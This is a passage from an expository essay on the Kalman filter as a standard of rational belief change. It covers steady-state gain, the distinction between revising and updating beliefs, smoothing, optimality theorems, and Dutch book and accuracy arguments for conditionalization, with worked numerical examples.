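Prediction adds the same amount of uncertainty each time, whereas a correction removes more when there is more to remove. The two come into balance. The variance after a correction is P⁻R/(P⁻ + R), and the next prediction adds Q. If the predicted variance is to be the same at every step, then

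P⁻ = P⁻R/(P⁻ + R) + Q

Multiplying out gives (P⁻)² − QP⁻ − QR = 0, and the positive solution is

P⁻ = (Q + √(Q² + 4QR))/2

Meinhold and Singpurwalla use Q = 1 and R = 2. The predicted variance is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and the gain is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. The correction lowers the variance to 1 and the next prediction raises it back to 2, so the gain is 0.5 at every step.

The starting belief soon stops mattering. The table shows the gain at successive readings with R = 2. The quantity drifts with Q = 1 in the first two columns of gains and is fixed in the last.

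| Reading | Drifting, vague start (P = 20) | Drifting, certain start (P = 0) | Fixed, vague start (P = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

By the fourth reading, a person who began with hardly any opinion and a person who began completely certain give new readings almost the same weight. If the quantity were fixed, the certain person would have a gain of zero and would never learn anything. Process noise lets this person learn, because the quantity may have changed since they were certain of it.

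The effect of a bad starting guess also fades. In another simulation, Meinhold and Singpurwalla deliberately set the first estimate at 4.18 when the true value was −0.35. Two readings later, the estimate was −0.35 and the true value was −0.49. The error shrank this quickly partly because, in their model, only half of the state, and so only half of any error, carried over from each step to the next.

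With Q = 0, learning dies out, as it should, because eventually there is almost nothing left to learn. In a QuantEcon exercise, the hidden value is always 10 and the belief starts with a mean of 8 and a variance of 1. Over 600 readings with R = 1, the probability that the belief gives to values more than 0.1 away from 10 falls erratically towards zero. By the end, the gain is below 0.002.

If Q is above zero, some uncertainty about the next value always remains. Another of QuantEcon's exercises compares the filter with a competitor who sees the true current state before forecasting the next one. The state has two components, with Q = 0.3 and R = 0.5 for each. The competitor's forecasts still have an error variance of 0.3, because nobody can foresee the next disturbance. The filter has only noisy readings, and its forecast error variances settle at about 0.40 and 0.41. Most of the filter's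 forecast error therefore comes from unpredictable disturbances, and better instruments could not remove it.

According to QuantEcon, the variance in a model with several quantities is guaranteed to settle if every eigenvalue of F is smaller than 1 in size, which means roughly that the effects of past disturbances fade. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the random walk's variance also settles even though its F is exactly 1.

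### How quickly old evidence loses weight

With a gain of 0.5, each new estimate is half the latest reading plus half the previous estimate. The previous estimate was itself half the reading before, and so on back. The latest reading therefore has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, the one before that 1/8. For any steady gain K, a reading that is j steps old has the weight

K(1 − K)ʲ

Forecasters call this *exponential smoothing*, and many have used it simply because it is easy and works well. Meinhold and Singpurwalla show that for a random walk it gives the same estimates as the Kalman filter.

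The weights fall with age because an old reading differs from the present value by its original error plus all the movement since. With Q = 1 and R = 2, a new reading has an error variance of 2, and one from ten steps ago has an error variance of 12.

The rule of always moving halfway to the latest reading looked irrational for a fixed temperature because the result depended on the order of the readings. But for a random walk with Q = 1, R = 2 and a starting variance of 1, the filter does exactly this. The order matters here because it shows which readings are more recent. A critic therefore needs to know whether a quantity changes over time before calling it a mistake to give extra weight to the latest news about it.

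The steady gain depends only on the ratio of Q to R. Doubling both doubles the variance of the belief but leaves the gain unchanged. For several ratios, the table gives the gain and the number of most recent readings that together hold at least 90% of the weight.

| Q/R | Steady gain | Readings holding 90% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 3 |
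| 10 | 0.92 | 1 |

A person should average over many readings when a quantity hardly moves and the instrument is poor, but rely almost entirely on the latest reading when the quantity moves a lot and the instrument is good. Two people may therefore both be right even if one responds strongly to new readings and the other barely responds, provided they are estimating different quantities.

The gain also limits how certain a person can become. The steady variance after a correction is K × R, which is the variance a person with no prior opinion would have after averaging 1/K readings of a fixed quantity. With a gain of 0.5, someone who has watched a random walk for thirty years knows its current value no better than they would know a fixed quantity after two readings. Long experience is still useful for other purposes, such as estimating Q and R.

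Gaps in the evidence raise the gain for a while. Suppose the person with Q = 1 and R = 2 goes ten steps without a reading. The variance rises from 1 to 11, and the next reading has a gain of 11/13, or about 0.85. Someone who has been out of touch should therefore be easier to persuade than someone who has followed events, even if both held the same opinion with the same confidence before the first lost touch.

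Few people could state the variance of their own process noise, Q, but it is easier to judge how much last month's evidence is still worth. Soyer describes a substitute for Q called *discounting*, which Mike West and Jeff Harrison developed. The person chooses a *discount factor* δ between 0 and 1, and the prediction step divides the variance by δ. With δ = 0.9, the variance grows by about 11% between readings. For a random walk, this is the same as multiplying the precision of all past evidence by 0.9 at each step, and the gain settles at 1 − δ, or 0.1.

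Economists had exponential smoothing before they had the Kalman filter. In 1956 Milton Friedman proposed that consumers forecast their income by a weighted average of past incomes, with weights that shrink by a constant factor. He defended the rule only as a plausible way to use the past. In 1960, the year of Kalman's paper, John Muth looked for a pattern of income that would make Friedman's rule the best possible forecast. He found one in which income is a random walk plus temporary noise. The best gain then depends on how a consumer's income varies, not on temperament. A consumer whose income changes mostly through lasting raises and job losses should have a high gain, and one whose income varies mostly through one-off bonuses should have a low one. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* restates Muth's argument with the Kalman filter.

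## Learning about the world and keeping up with its changes

People change their minds either because they learn more about a situation or because the situation itself changes. The Kalman filter handles these in separate steps. Logicians draw the same distinction for beliefs that aren't expressed as numbers.

Their usual starting point is the *AGM model*, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls it the dominant theory in the field. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, along with everything that follows from them, and lists rules for accepting a new sentence that may contradict the old ones. In a paper first presented in 1991, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, argued that these rules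 suit only one of the two reasons for changing one's mind. They call it *revision* when a person gets new information about a static world. They call it *update* when the world has changed and the beliefs have to catch up, as when a company raises an employee's salary and corrects its database. (Statisticians use "update" more loosely, for any change of belief.)

### One sentence, two conclusions

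In a common version of Katsuno and Mendelzon's example, you know that either a book or a magazine is on a table in the next room, but not both. You then learn that the book is on the table. If you learn this from a photograph of the undisturbed room, you should conclude that the magazine is not on the table. If you learn it because a robot put the book there, you should not conclude this, because the magazine may already have been on the table. If you started at 50% for each, the probability that the magazine is on the table falls to zero after the photograph but stays at 50% after the robot's visit.

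The AGM rules lead in both cases to the conclusion you would draw from the photograph. One of them requires you to keep all your old beliefs if the new sentence doesn't contradict them. Your old belief that only one of the two is on the table is consistent with "the book is on the table", so you keep it and conclude that the magazine isn't on the table. Katsuno and Mendelzon's corresponding rule for update is weaker. It guarantees that you keep all your old beliefs only if you already believed the new sentence.

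In *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, Bonanno (2024) argues that revision and update have more in common than people usually suppose. Six of the eight AGM rules for revision also hold for update, and the other two are stronger versions of update rules. Even so, a small difference in the rules can change what you believe, such as whether you expect to find a magazine.

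### The filter's two steps

The correction step revises a belief about the current state of the world. For example, a person uses a thermometer reading to improve their belief about the temperature, which the reading does not change. The prediction step adjusts a belief to account for a change in the world.

The supermarket example from the previous section shows the same contrast as the book and the magazine. A receipt that raised the shopper's estimate for one store by 4% also raised the estimate for the second by 2%, because it was evidence that prices had been higher all along. If the shopper instead learns that the first store raised its prices by 4% this morning, the increase enters the law of motion as a known constant. It adds 4% to the first estimate and nothing to the second, unless the stores copy each other's prices.

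Katsuno and Mendelzon's update starts from a sentence that describes the result of the change, whereas the filter's prediction step can work from the law of motion alone. But Lang's *Belief Update Revisited* describes update as working out the effects of an action without feedback about how it turned out, and the filter does the same between observations.

The filter is also more flexible about changes that happen without intervention. Under Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules, learning something you already believe changes nothing. Suppose you think a cup of coffee is 40 degrees above room temperature, and ten minutes later someone tells you it is still warm. You already believed that, so the rule leaves your estimate unchanged, although the coffee has been cooling. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, criticize the rule because it doesn't allow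 for states that change into others by themselves. In the filter, the transition matrix F describes such changes.

### Why ordinary changes of mind involve both

In *Generalized Update*, Boutilier (1995) argues that people routinely have to both revise and update their beliefs in response to the same observation. For example, someone dips litmus paper into a beaker that contains either an acid, which turns the paper red, or a base, which turns it blue. The paper turns blue, so the beaker almost certainly contains a base. Katsuno and Mendelzon's update does not allow this conclusion. Because the paper has changed color, update requires the person to take each initial possibility and find the most plausible way it could have led to blue paper. For the acid, this would take something extraordinary, such as a failed test or a switched beaker, but the acid remains a possibility.

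Boutilier's alternative ranks possibilities by how surprising they are, with 0 for the least surprising, and scores each explanation by adding the ranks of its parts. Suppose a woman thinks she left her book on the patio (rank 0), though she may have left it inside (1). Overnight, probably nothing happened (0), but it may have rained (1) or the sprinkler may have come on (2). In the morning the grass is wet. The best explanation, with the lowest total (1), is that the book was on the patio and it rained, so she concludes that the book is wet.

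If she then hears that the book is dry, two explanations tie at a rank of 2. Either the sprinkler came on and missed the book on the patio, or it rained and the book was inside. She no longer knows where she left it. If the sprinkler had a rank of 3, she would conclude that the book had been inside all along, using evidence about this morning to correct a belief about last night.

Correcting a belief about the past can also change expectations. A warehouse controller thinks it is snowing on Route 1 and expects all the trucks to be late, but one arrives on time. If the most likely explanation is that it didn't snow, the controller should expect the other trucks to be on time too.

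Boutilier proves that his method gives the same beliefs as moving the whole ranking forward one step and then revising it by the observation. These steps are the filter's prediction and correction, except that Boutilier adds ranks where the filter multiplies probabilities. If nothing can happen between observations, the method reduces to AGM revision, just as the filter reduces to the rule for a fixed temperature when F is 1 and Q is 0.

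### A Kalman filter without numbers

*Kalman-like filtering in a qualitative setting*, a draft of a paper Benferhat, Dubois and Prade published in 2000, makes the link to the filter explicit. Their version needs only an ordered scale of how possible each state is, which could consist of words such as normal, surprising, very surprising and impossible.

To predict, the person considers every route from a present state to a future one. A route is as possible as the less possible of its two parts, the starting state and the change. A future state is as possible as the most possible route to it. To correct the prediction, the person marks the states that the observation excludes as impossible, raises the most possible of the remaining states to "normal", and leaves the others unchanged.

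Suppose a machine is almost certainly working today. It would be surprising for a working machine to become worn by tomorrow, and very surprising for it to break. It would also be surprising for a worn machine to break, and worn machines don't repair themselves. Tomorrow the machine makes a grinding noise that a working machine never makes.

| State | Belief today | Predicted for tomorrow | After the noise |
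|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Normal | Normal | Impossible |
| Worn | Very surprising | Surprising | Normal |
| Broken | Impossible | Very surprising | Very surprising |

As in the numerical filter, prediction makes the belief less definite and observation makes it more definite. So the distinction between the two steps does not depend on bell curves, or even probabilities.

Describing uncertainty in words instead of probabilities loses some information. Ten surprising ways for the machine to wear out make wear no more likely than one does, because only the most plausible way counts, whereas probabilities would add up. There is also no Kalman gain, so the person cannot move part of the way towards a doubtful reading or become gradually more confident as similar readings accumulate.

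### Moving probability to the nearest possibility

Another way to respond to a change is *imaging*, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1976 while studying the probability of "if" sentences. Conditioning on a sentence removes the possibilities in which it is false and scales up the rest in proportion. Imaging instead moves the probability of each removed possibility to the most similar one in which the sentence is true.

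In the example of the book and the magazine, imaging gives the right answer for the robot's visit. The sentence "the book is on the table" excludes the possibility that only the magazine is there. The most similar possibility still allowed is that both are there, so imaging raises its probability from zero to 50%. Conditioning cannot do this, because scaling up a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

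The two rules also differ for a continuous quantity. Suppose a person's belief about a room's temperature has a mean of 70 degrees and a variance of 20, and they learn that the room is at 75 degrees or more. Conditioning cuts off everything below 75 and leaves a mean of about 77.2. Imaging moves the 87% of the probability that was below 75 to exactly 75. Imaging is right if somebody has just set a thermostat that heats the room to 75 whenever it is colder, but wrong if a warning light shows that the room was already at 75 or more.

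Benferhat and colleagues show that imaging is a special case of their filter, in which the law of motion sends every state to the nearest one where a given sentence is true, and no observation follows. The filter can also move states in which that sentence is already true. Imaging never does, so it would again leave the warm coffee at 40 degrees.

Imaging also ignores how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. Suppose a beaker is equally likely to contain an acid or a base, and litmus paper shows the wrong color 1% of the time. If the paper turns blue, indicating a base, imaging moves the 50% probability of an acid to the case where the beaker contains an acid and the test failed, so the probability of an acid stays at 50%. The filter compares how likely the blue result is under each hypothesis and lowers the probability of an acid to 1%.

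### Whether prediction needs a rule of its own

Prediction appears to be a separate norm from conditionalization. Conditionalization governs how a person responds to evidence, but the prediction step changes beliefs when no evidence has come in. It can even make a person uncertain about something they were certain of, which conditioning cannot do. For example, if a person knows the exact value of a random walk today, the variance P of their estimate is 0, and the prediction step raises it to Q tomorrow.

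"The temperature" refers to a different quantity each day. Suppose that on Monday a person's belief about Monday's temperature has a variance of 1 and their belief about Tuesday's has a variance of 2. On Tuesday morning, before they look at the thermometer, both beliefs are unchanged. The person has only switched from using the first as their belief about "the temperature" to using the second.

In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern (1999) show that revision and update both come from conditioning on what a person observes, if the person has beliefs about whole histories, meaning complete accounts of what happens over time. In their view, revision can apply in a changing world as long as the truth of each sentence stays fixed, which any sentence can satisfy by including a time, as in "the block is on the table at noon".

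Suppose again that either the book or the magazine was on the table at 2 o'clock, with equal probability. A robot has a 40% chance of visiting before 3 o'clock, and if it does, it makes sure that the book is on the table. This makes four possible histories:

| On the table at 2 | Robot visits | On the table at 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | No | Book | 30% |
| Book | Yes | Book | 20% |
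| Magazine | No | Magazine | 30% |
| Magazine | Yes | Both | 20% |

Conditioning removes the rows that the evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If you learn that the book was on the table at 2 o'clock, the magazine cannot be there at 3. If you learn instead that the robot visited, the magazine has a 50% chance of being there. These are the answers for revision and update respectively, and both come from conditioning.

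If you learn only that the book is on the table at 3 o'clock, three rows remain, and the chance that the magazine is also there is 20/70, or about 29%. Here you cannot tell whether the news reflects a change. Rens (2016), in *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination*, handles such cases by mixing the results of revision and update, with a separate factor for how strongly the news signals a change. Beliefs about histories don't need this factor. The evidence makes it 57% likely that the robot visited, and multiplying this by the 50% chance that the magazine is there after a visit gives 29%.

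The filter's equations follow in the same way. Suppose yesterday's value of a random walk has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and Q is 1. Today's value is yesterday's plus an unknown change, so it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. The person's belief yesterday already implied these figures, and the prediction step only works them out. An instrument with R = 2 now gives a reading of 4. Conditioning today's value on this reading gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, as the correction step does.

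Someone who has beliefs about whole histories and conditionalizes on the evidence doesn't need a separate norm for prediction. The Markov property lets the filter reach the same beliefs about today without storing those histories. But the person also needs to know what day it is. Someone who wakes from a coma has to work out how many prediction steps to take, and beliefs about what the world is like on each date are not enough to determine that number.

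Conditionalization also leaves open which histories are likely to begin with. Friedman and Halpern find that Katsuno and Mendelzon's update corresponds to beliefs that favor histories in which unusual events happen as late as possible. Someone with such beliefs who parks a car on Monday and finds it missing on Thursday would conclude that it was stolen just before the discovery, although a thief could have come on any of the nights. The Kalman filter does not favor late changes. If a random walk is known to be at exactly 0 on Monday and exactly 4 on Wednesday, with the same Q each day, the best estimate for Tuesday is 2, which attributes half of the change to each day.

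### Hindsight

If a person has beliefs about whole histories, a new reading also changes their beliefs about the past. Engineers call this *smoothing*. In the example with a reading of 4, the covariance between yesterday's value and today's is 1, because any error in the belief about yesterday carries over into today. The innovation is 4 and has a variance of 2 + 2 = 4, so the gain for yesterday's value is 1/4. The estimate for yesterday rises from 0 to 1, and its variance falls from 1 to 0.75.

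As with the moving object in the previous section, the surprise has three explanations: yesterday's value was probably 1 higher than the person thought, it probably rose by another 1 overnight, and the instrument probably read 2 too high.

A person who has already revised today's estimate does not need to return to the reading. For a random walk, the revision to yesterday's estimate is a fixed share of the revision to today's:

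new estimate for yesterday = m + C × (new estimate for today − predicted value for today)

C = P/(P + Q)

Here m and P are the mean and variance that the person had yesterday. C is 1/2, and today's estimate ended up 2 above its prediction, so yesterday's estimate rises by 1. If Q were very large, C would be close to zero, because today's value would be weak evidence of yesterday's.

Later readings continue to improve the estimate for yesterday, but by less and less. If tomorrow's reading is 6, which is 4 above the prediction of 2, the estimate for tomorrow becomes 4, today's rises from 2 to 3, and yesterday's rises from 1 to 1.5. The variance for yesterday falls only from 0.75 to about 0.69. It will never fall below about 0.67, however many readings follow, because each day's random change makes later values less informative about yesterday's.

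Logicians have a simpler form of hindsight called *postdiction*, which Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues define as reasoning from a present belief and a known action to what was true before the action. When beliefs are just sets of possibilities, postdiction gives every earlier state from which the action could have led to a state the person now considers possible. Smoothing also weights those earlier states by how likely the person thought they were at the time.

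The estimate of 0 for yesterday was not a mistake, even though the person now prefers 1, because the two estimates rest on different evidence. Before today's reading, the person could foresee that the estimate for yesterday would probably change, but not in which direction. If they could have predicted that it would rise, they should have raised it already. The expected revision was therefore zero. Its variance was 0.25, which equals the amount by which today's reading reduces the variance of the estimate for yesterday.

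For example, suppose a doctor finds a patient's temperature normal in the evening and sends the patient home. After a high reading the next morning, the doctor may conclude that the patient probably already had a slight fever that evening, and should then correct the record of when the illness began. But anyone judging the decision to send the patient home should use the evening's estimate and its variance, because those were the best the doctor had at the time.

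## What is proved optimal, and whether that makes the filter a standard of rationality

When engineers call the Kalman filter optimal, they are referring to two theorems with different assumptions. Both theorems are about the size of errors, so they don't by themselves show that anyone who updates differently is irrational. In their engineering textbook *Optimal Filtering*, Anderson and Moore (1979) praise optimality on the condition that one is happy with the criterion that defines what is best.

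### Two theorems about error

Both theorems assume the linear model described earlier, with known F, H, Q and R. The first also needs the other conditions listed there, above all that the starting belief and both kinds of noise are normal. The full Bayesian posterior for the state, given the observations so far, is then exactly the normal distribution with the filter's mean m and covariance P. No other estimate, linear or not, has a smaller expected squared error than m. Because this distribution is symmetric with a single peak, m is also the most probable value and the estimate with the smallest expected absolute error, so a person does not have to choose among these goals.

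The second theorem does not assume bell curves, only that the noise has a mean of zero and a known variance, and that the errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the starting state. The filter then has the smallest expected squared error of any *linear rule*, meaning a rule that sets the estimate to a weighted sum of the observations plus a constant. Gauss proved a precursor to this result in the 1820s. As Pollock recounts in *Recursive Estimation and the Kalman Filter*, he showed that least squares has the smallest mean squared error of all linear unbiased estimators. Anderson and Moore warn that their proof of the second theorem does not show that the filter is the best rule overall.

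Kalman treated the normal case as a corollary, but people often confuse the two theorems and conclude that the filter requires normal noise. In *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter*, Uhlmann and Julier collect a dozen published passages that could give a newcomer this impression. As a result, they say, people who know that their errors are not normal often reject the filter for something more complicated or makeshift.

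Uhlmann and Julier are right that the filter does not need normal noise, but their conclusion that it minimizes mean squared error without that assumption is true only among linear rules. Suppose a hidden quantity is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the instrument's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and +1. The quantity has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 1/3, so the gain is 0.75 and the filter's expected squared error is 0.25. Given a reading of 0.4, the filter estimates 0.3, but the quantity must be +1, because a quantity of −1 could not produce a positive reading. The nonlinear rule "take the sign of the reading" is always right.

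Some engineers exploit this gap. *Goggin's corrected Kalman Filter* (2025) analyzes a method that transforms each observation nonlinearly before a Kalman-style update. When the observation noise is normal, the method reduces to the ordinary filter. The paper proves that the ordinary filter is strictly suboptimal in one non-normal setting, though it still beats two trivial rules there.

### A variance that is right only on average

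The filter can also get the mean right and the uncertainty wrong. Suppose again that the hidden quantity is +1 or −1 with equal chance, but that the error is now also exactly +1 or −1 with equal chance. Both variances are 1, so the gain is 0.5 and the filter's new variance is 0.5. Only three readings are possible:

| Reading | Chance | Filter's mean | Correct mean | Filter's variance | Correct variance |
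|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −2 | 25% | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the reading is 2, the quantity must be +1, because only +1 plus an error of +1 makes 2. Likewise, if the reading is −2, the quantity must be −1. A reading of 0 leaves +1 and −1 equally likely. The filter's mean is correct in all three cases. Its variance of 0.5 is not correct in any of them, but it equals the average of the correct variances, weighted by how often each reading occurs.

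Anderson and Moore explain that with normal noise, P is the error variance for the particular readings that arrived. Without normal noise, P is in general only the method's error variance averaged over all the readings that might have arrived. An engineer choosing an instrument needs that average, but a person who has just seen a reading of 2 needs to know how uncertain to be now.

At the next reading, the wrong variance makes the mean wrong as well. After a reading of 2, the person should be certain and ignore later readings. The filter still has a variance of 0.5, so it gives the next reading a gain of 1/3, and if that reading is 0, the estimate falls from 1 to 0.67. Over all pairs of readings, the mean squared error is 0.33 for the filter and 0.25 for a Bayesian who uses the actual distributions.

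The linear rule can give the correct mean even when the noise is not normal. Astfalck, Bird and Williamson (2024), in *Generalised Bayes Linear Inference*, point out that it gives the exact posterior mean whenever that mean is a linear function of the data, as it is in many standard models of counts and proportions. For example, if a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, then after h heads in n tosses both Bayes' theorem and the linear rule give an expected chance of (h + 1)/(n + 2). The linear rule's variance, however, is right only on average. After two tosses, it is about 0.042 whether the coin landed heads twice or once, while the correct values are 0.0375 for two heads and 0.05 for one head and one tail.

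Uhlmann and Julier acknowledge that without assuming a normal distribution, the filter cannot give the probability that a position estimate is within a meter of the truth. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of one meter, that probability is about 68%. If only the variance is known, it could be zero, because the error might always be exactly one meter in one direction or the other. They think this limitation is acceptable, since hardly any real application has exactly normal noise, and an engineer who does not know a variance can use a cautious upper limit. The limitation matters more for a theory of people's opinions, which include such probabilities.

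### Beliefs that consist of means and variances

*Bayes linear statistics*, which the statistician Michael Goldstein introduced in 1981, treats the linear rule as a method in its own right, although the second theorem seems to make it a compromise for people who cannot do the full Bayesian calculation. It builds on the work of Bruno de Finetti, who argued that the basic unit of belief should be the expectation rather than the probability. Your expectation of a quantity is the number you would name if you were to incur a penalty proportional to its squared distance from the true value. A probability is then a special case, the expectation of a quantity that equals 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false.

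On this view, a person can have means, variances and covariances without having a complete probability distribution. For ten yes-or-no questions, a full distribution requires 1,023 probabilities, while the means and covariances require only 55 numbers. Goldstein and Wooff, in *Bayes Linear Statistics*, recommend such partial descriptions for complex problems in which nobody could supply a meaningful full prior.

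If X is the quantity of interest, D is the data, E stands for expectation, and cov and var for covariance and variance, the rule for revising a belief is

new E(X) = E(X) + cov(X, D) var(D)⁻¹ (D − E(D))

This is the filter's correction step in different notation.

The two theorems provide one defense of the linear rule. For given means and variances, its expected squared error is the same whatever the distributions are, and if they are normal, every other rule does worse. A person who has no opinion beyond means and variances has not ruled out the normal case, so any other rule would give them a larger expected error in a case they consider possible. In the lecture slides *Temporal coherence*, Goldstein expresses the same guarantee as an upper bound. The expected posterior variance under any full prior with those means and variances cannot exceed the variance that the linear rule gives.

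Goldstein also reverses the usual ranking of the two methods. If the data are a set of yes-or-no entries, exactly one of which will be "yes", the linear rule gives the same answer as conditioning. He therefore regards full Bayesian analysis as one special case of the linear method, "of no greater or lesser interest than any other". The example with errors spread between −1 and +1 shows that the quality of the answer depends on which features of the data a person feeds into the rule. If the dial reads 0.4 and the person applies the linear rule to that number, the estimate is 0.3. If the person records only whether the reading was positive and applies the rule to that record, the estimate is exactly +1.

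This defense applies only to people who have no further opinions. Anyone who knows that the hidden quantity is +1 or −1 knows more than its mean and variance, and the linear rule does not use that extra knowledge. It can even produce impossible estimates, such as 1.35 from a reading of 1.8 in the same example. Astfalck and colleagues handle such cases by looking for the closest estimate that respects the limits on the quantity.

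### The argument for the filter as a norm

The case for treating the filter as a standard of rationality has four premises:

1. A rational person conditionalizes on the evidence.
2. In a linear model with normal noise, conditionalizing on the observations is the same as Kalman filtering.
3. The person's model is linear with normal noise, and its noise levels are right.
4. The errors in the observations are unbiased and independent.

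Therefore, the person should update as the filter does.

Premise 2 is the first theorem. It covers both the prediction and correction steps, because a person with beliefs about whole histories gets both by conditionalizing. The second theorem could not replace it, because when the noise is not normal, conditionalizing and the linear rule can disagree, and a person who follows premise 1 then has to abandon the filter. Premises 3 and 4 are about particular people and evidence, and are tested in later sections. Only premise 1 is about rationality in general, and philosophers have defended it in two main ways.

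### The argument from sure losses

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a person considers individually fair but that together guarantee a loss. David Lewis devised one against people who plan to respond to evidence in a way other than conditionalizing. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through an example in which three bets guarantee a loss of two cents.

Suppose the bets are about the weather. A woman thinks there is a 20% chance that the barometer will fall tonight, and a 50% chance of rain tomorrow if it does. But she plans to become 60% confident of rain if she sees it fall. A bookmaker who knows this offers her three bets:

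- She pays $0.02 for a ticket that is worth $0.10 if the barometer falls.
- She sells the bookmaker, for $0.50, a ticket that is worth $1 if it rains. If the barometer doesn't fall, the bet is off and she returns the money.
- If the barometer falls, she buys the same kind of rain ticket from the bookmaker for $0.60.

Each price matches her own probabilities at the time of the bet. If the barometer doesn't fall, she loses $0.02. If it does, she makes $0.08 on the first bet, but she has sold a rain ticket for $0.50 and bought an identical one for $0.60, so she again loses $0.02 whether or not it rains. If she had planned to be 50% confident, the bookmaker could not have guaranteed her a loss.

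The main objection is that a test based on bets of this kind would also class reasonable people as irrational. Suppose a sober man knows that after several drinks he will be 90% sure he can drive home safely, but now thinks the chance is much lower. The bookmaker can buy a bet on this from him at a low price now and sell it back for more this evening. To avoid the loss, he would have to follow the *Reflection Principle*, under which people should adopt today the confidence they expect to have later, but it would be unwise for him to do so.

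*Diachronic Dutch book arguments* develops this objection. The philosopher Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate the sure losses that reveal a fault from those that don't, but the paper argues that the test is too demanding and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. If so, a sure loss does not by itself show that someone is irrational, and the woman with the barometer needs some other reason to change her plan.

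Lewis's argument is also limited to the conclusion that a person ought to *plan* to conditionalize, as *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) puts it. The bookmaker has to know the woman's plan to choose which side of the second bet to take. If she had no plan, and might have ended up at either 40% or 60%, he could not have guaranteed himself a profit.

Goldstein makes a more radical complaint. The price a person puts on a bet that is called off unless the barometer falls reflects what they think now. He sees no obvious link between that price and what they will think after seeing the barometer fall, since by then they may have had an insight they could not have anticipated.

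He replaces conditionalization with a weaker principle. If you know that you will not prefer option B to option A at some later time, you should not strictly prefer B now. By definition, your later expectation will be the number you then choose to minimize a squared penalty. You therefore know that you will not then prefer the linear rule's number to your own, and you should not prefer it now. From this Goldstein derives

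later expectation = linear estimate + a remainder

The person judges in advance that the remainder has a mean of zero and is uncorrelated with the data. In the thermometer example, the linear estimate after a reading of 78 was 76.4 degrees. A person might end up at 77 instead, because they have meanwhile thought of the sun on the wall. The filter's answer is therefore a forecast of the person's opinion, and a person who departs from it is not necessarily mistaken. The drinker is a counterexample to this principle too, but Goldstein says only that the principle will often seem reasonable, not that rationality requires it.

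### The argument from accuracy

The other defense of premise 1 is about truth rather than money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes the general form. The argument first sets conditions on a measure of the value of beliefs, then applies an ordinary principle of decision theory to that measure. Greaves and Wallace used this approach in *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006) to show that conditionalizing has the highest expected value of any way of responding to evidence.

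A common measure of inaccuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared distance between a probability and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It is one of the *strictly proper* measures, under which a person expects her own probabilities to be more accurate than any alternative. By the woman's present estimate, the chance of rain if the barometer falls is 50%. In that case, a confidence of 50% would have an expected Brier score of 0.25, and her planned confidence of 60% would have one of (0.5 × 0.16) + (0.5 × 0.36) = 0.26. Since the barometer has only a 20% chance of falling, her plan raises her overall expected score by 0.002, a small increase in inaccuracy that she has no reason to accept.

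*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) gives the general proof in a few lines, and it has the same structure. For each thing the person might learn, the conditional probabilities do best by the person's own estimate. Weighting each of these results by the probability of learning that thing, then adding them up, shows that the whole plan does best. In the thermometer example, for instance, moving halfway to the reading had a larger expected squared error than using the filter's gain.

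The same reasoning counts against the filter when the noise is known not to be normal. In the example with errors spread between −1 and +1, the person expects a squared error of 0.25 from the linear rule and zero from conditionalizing. So the accuracy argument supports the filter only when premise 2 applies.

The most disputed assumption of the accuracy argument is that only accuracy makes beliefs good. In *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) cast doubt on this and object that proving attractive theorems from an assumption does not justify it. If explanatory power also matters, for instance, the plan with the highest expected accuracy may not be the best plan. This objection is weaker for the beliefs the filter describes, because someone estimating a temperature or a position usually wants little besides being close to the true value.

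Like the Dutch book argument, this argument is about plans. A person could agree that conditionalizing was the best plan and still ask why they should stick to it once the evidence is in. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) returns to an argument that avoids this question because it is about which beliefs are best after the evidence has arrived. The person chooses the beliefs that maximize expected accuracy over the possibilities the evidence leaves open, weighting each possibility by its old probability. But apart from a scaling factor, those weights are the conditionalized probabilities. A critic who doubts that new beliefs should still depend on old probabilities is unlikely to accept those weights.

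Both defenses also make assumptions about the evidence. Pettigrew (2020) credits Michael Rescorla with noticing that the standard versions assume people become certain only of truths. Someone who misreads a thermometer and becomes certain that it showed 87 when it showed 78 violates that assumption. Rescorla repaired the betting argument to cover such cases, and Pettigrew did the same for an accuracy argument. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, notes that the betting theorems also need substantial assumptions about which evidence a person might acquire. The earlier example of the crewmate who calls out only some of the readings shows why those assumptions matter.

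### Being coherent and being right

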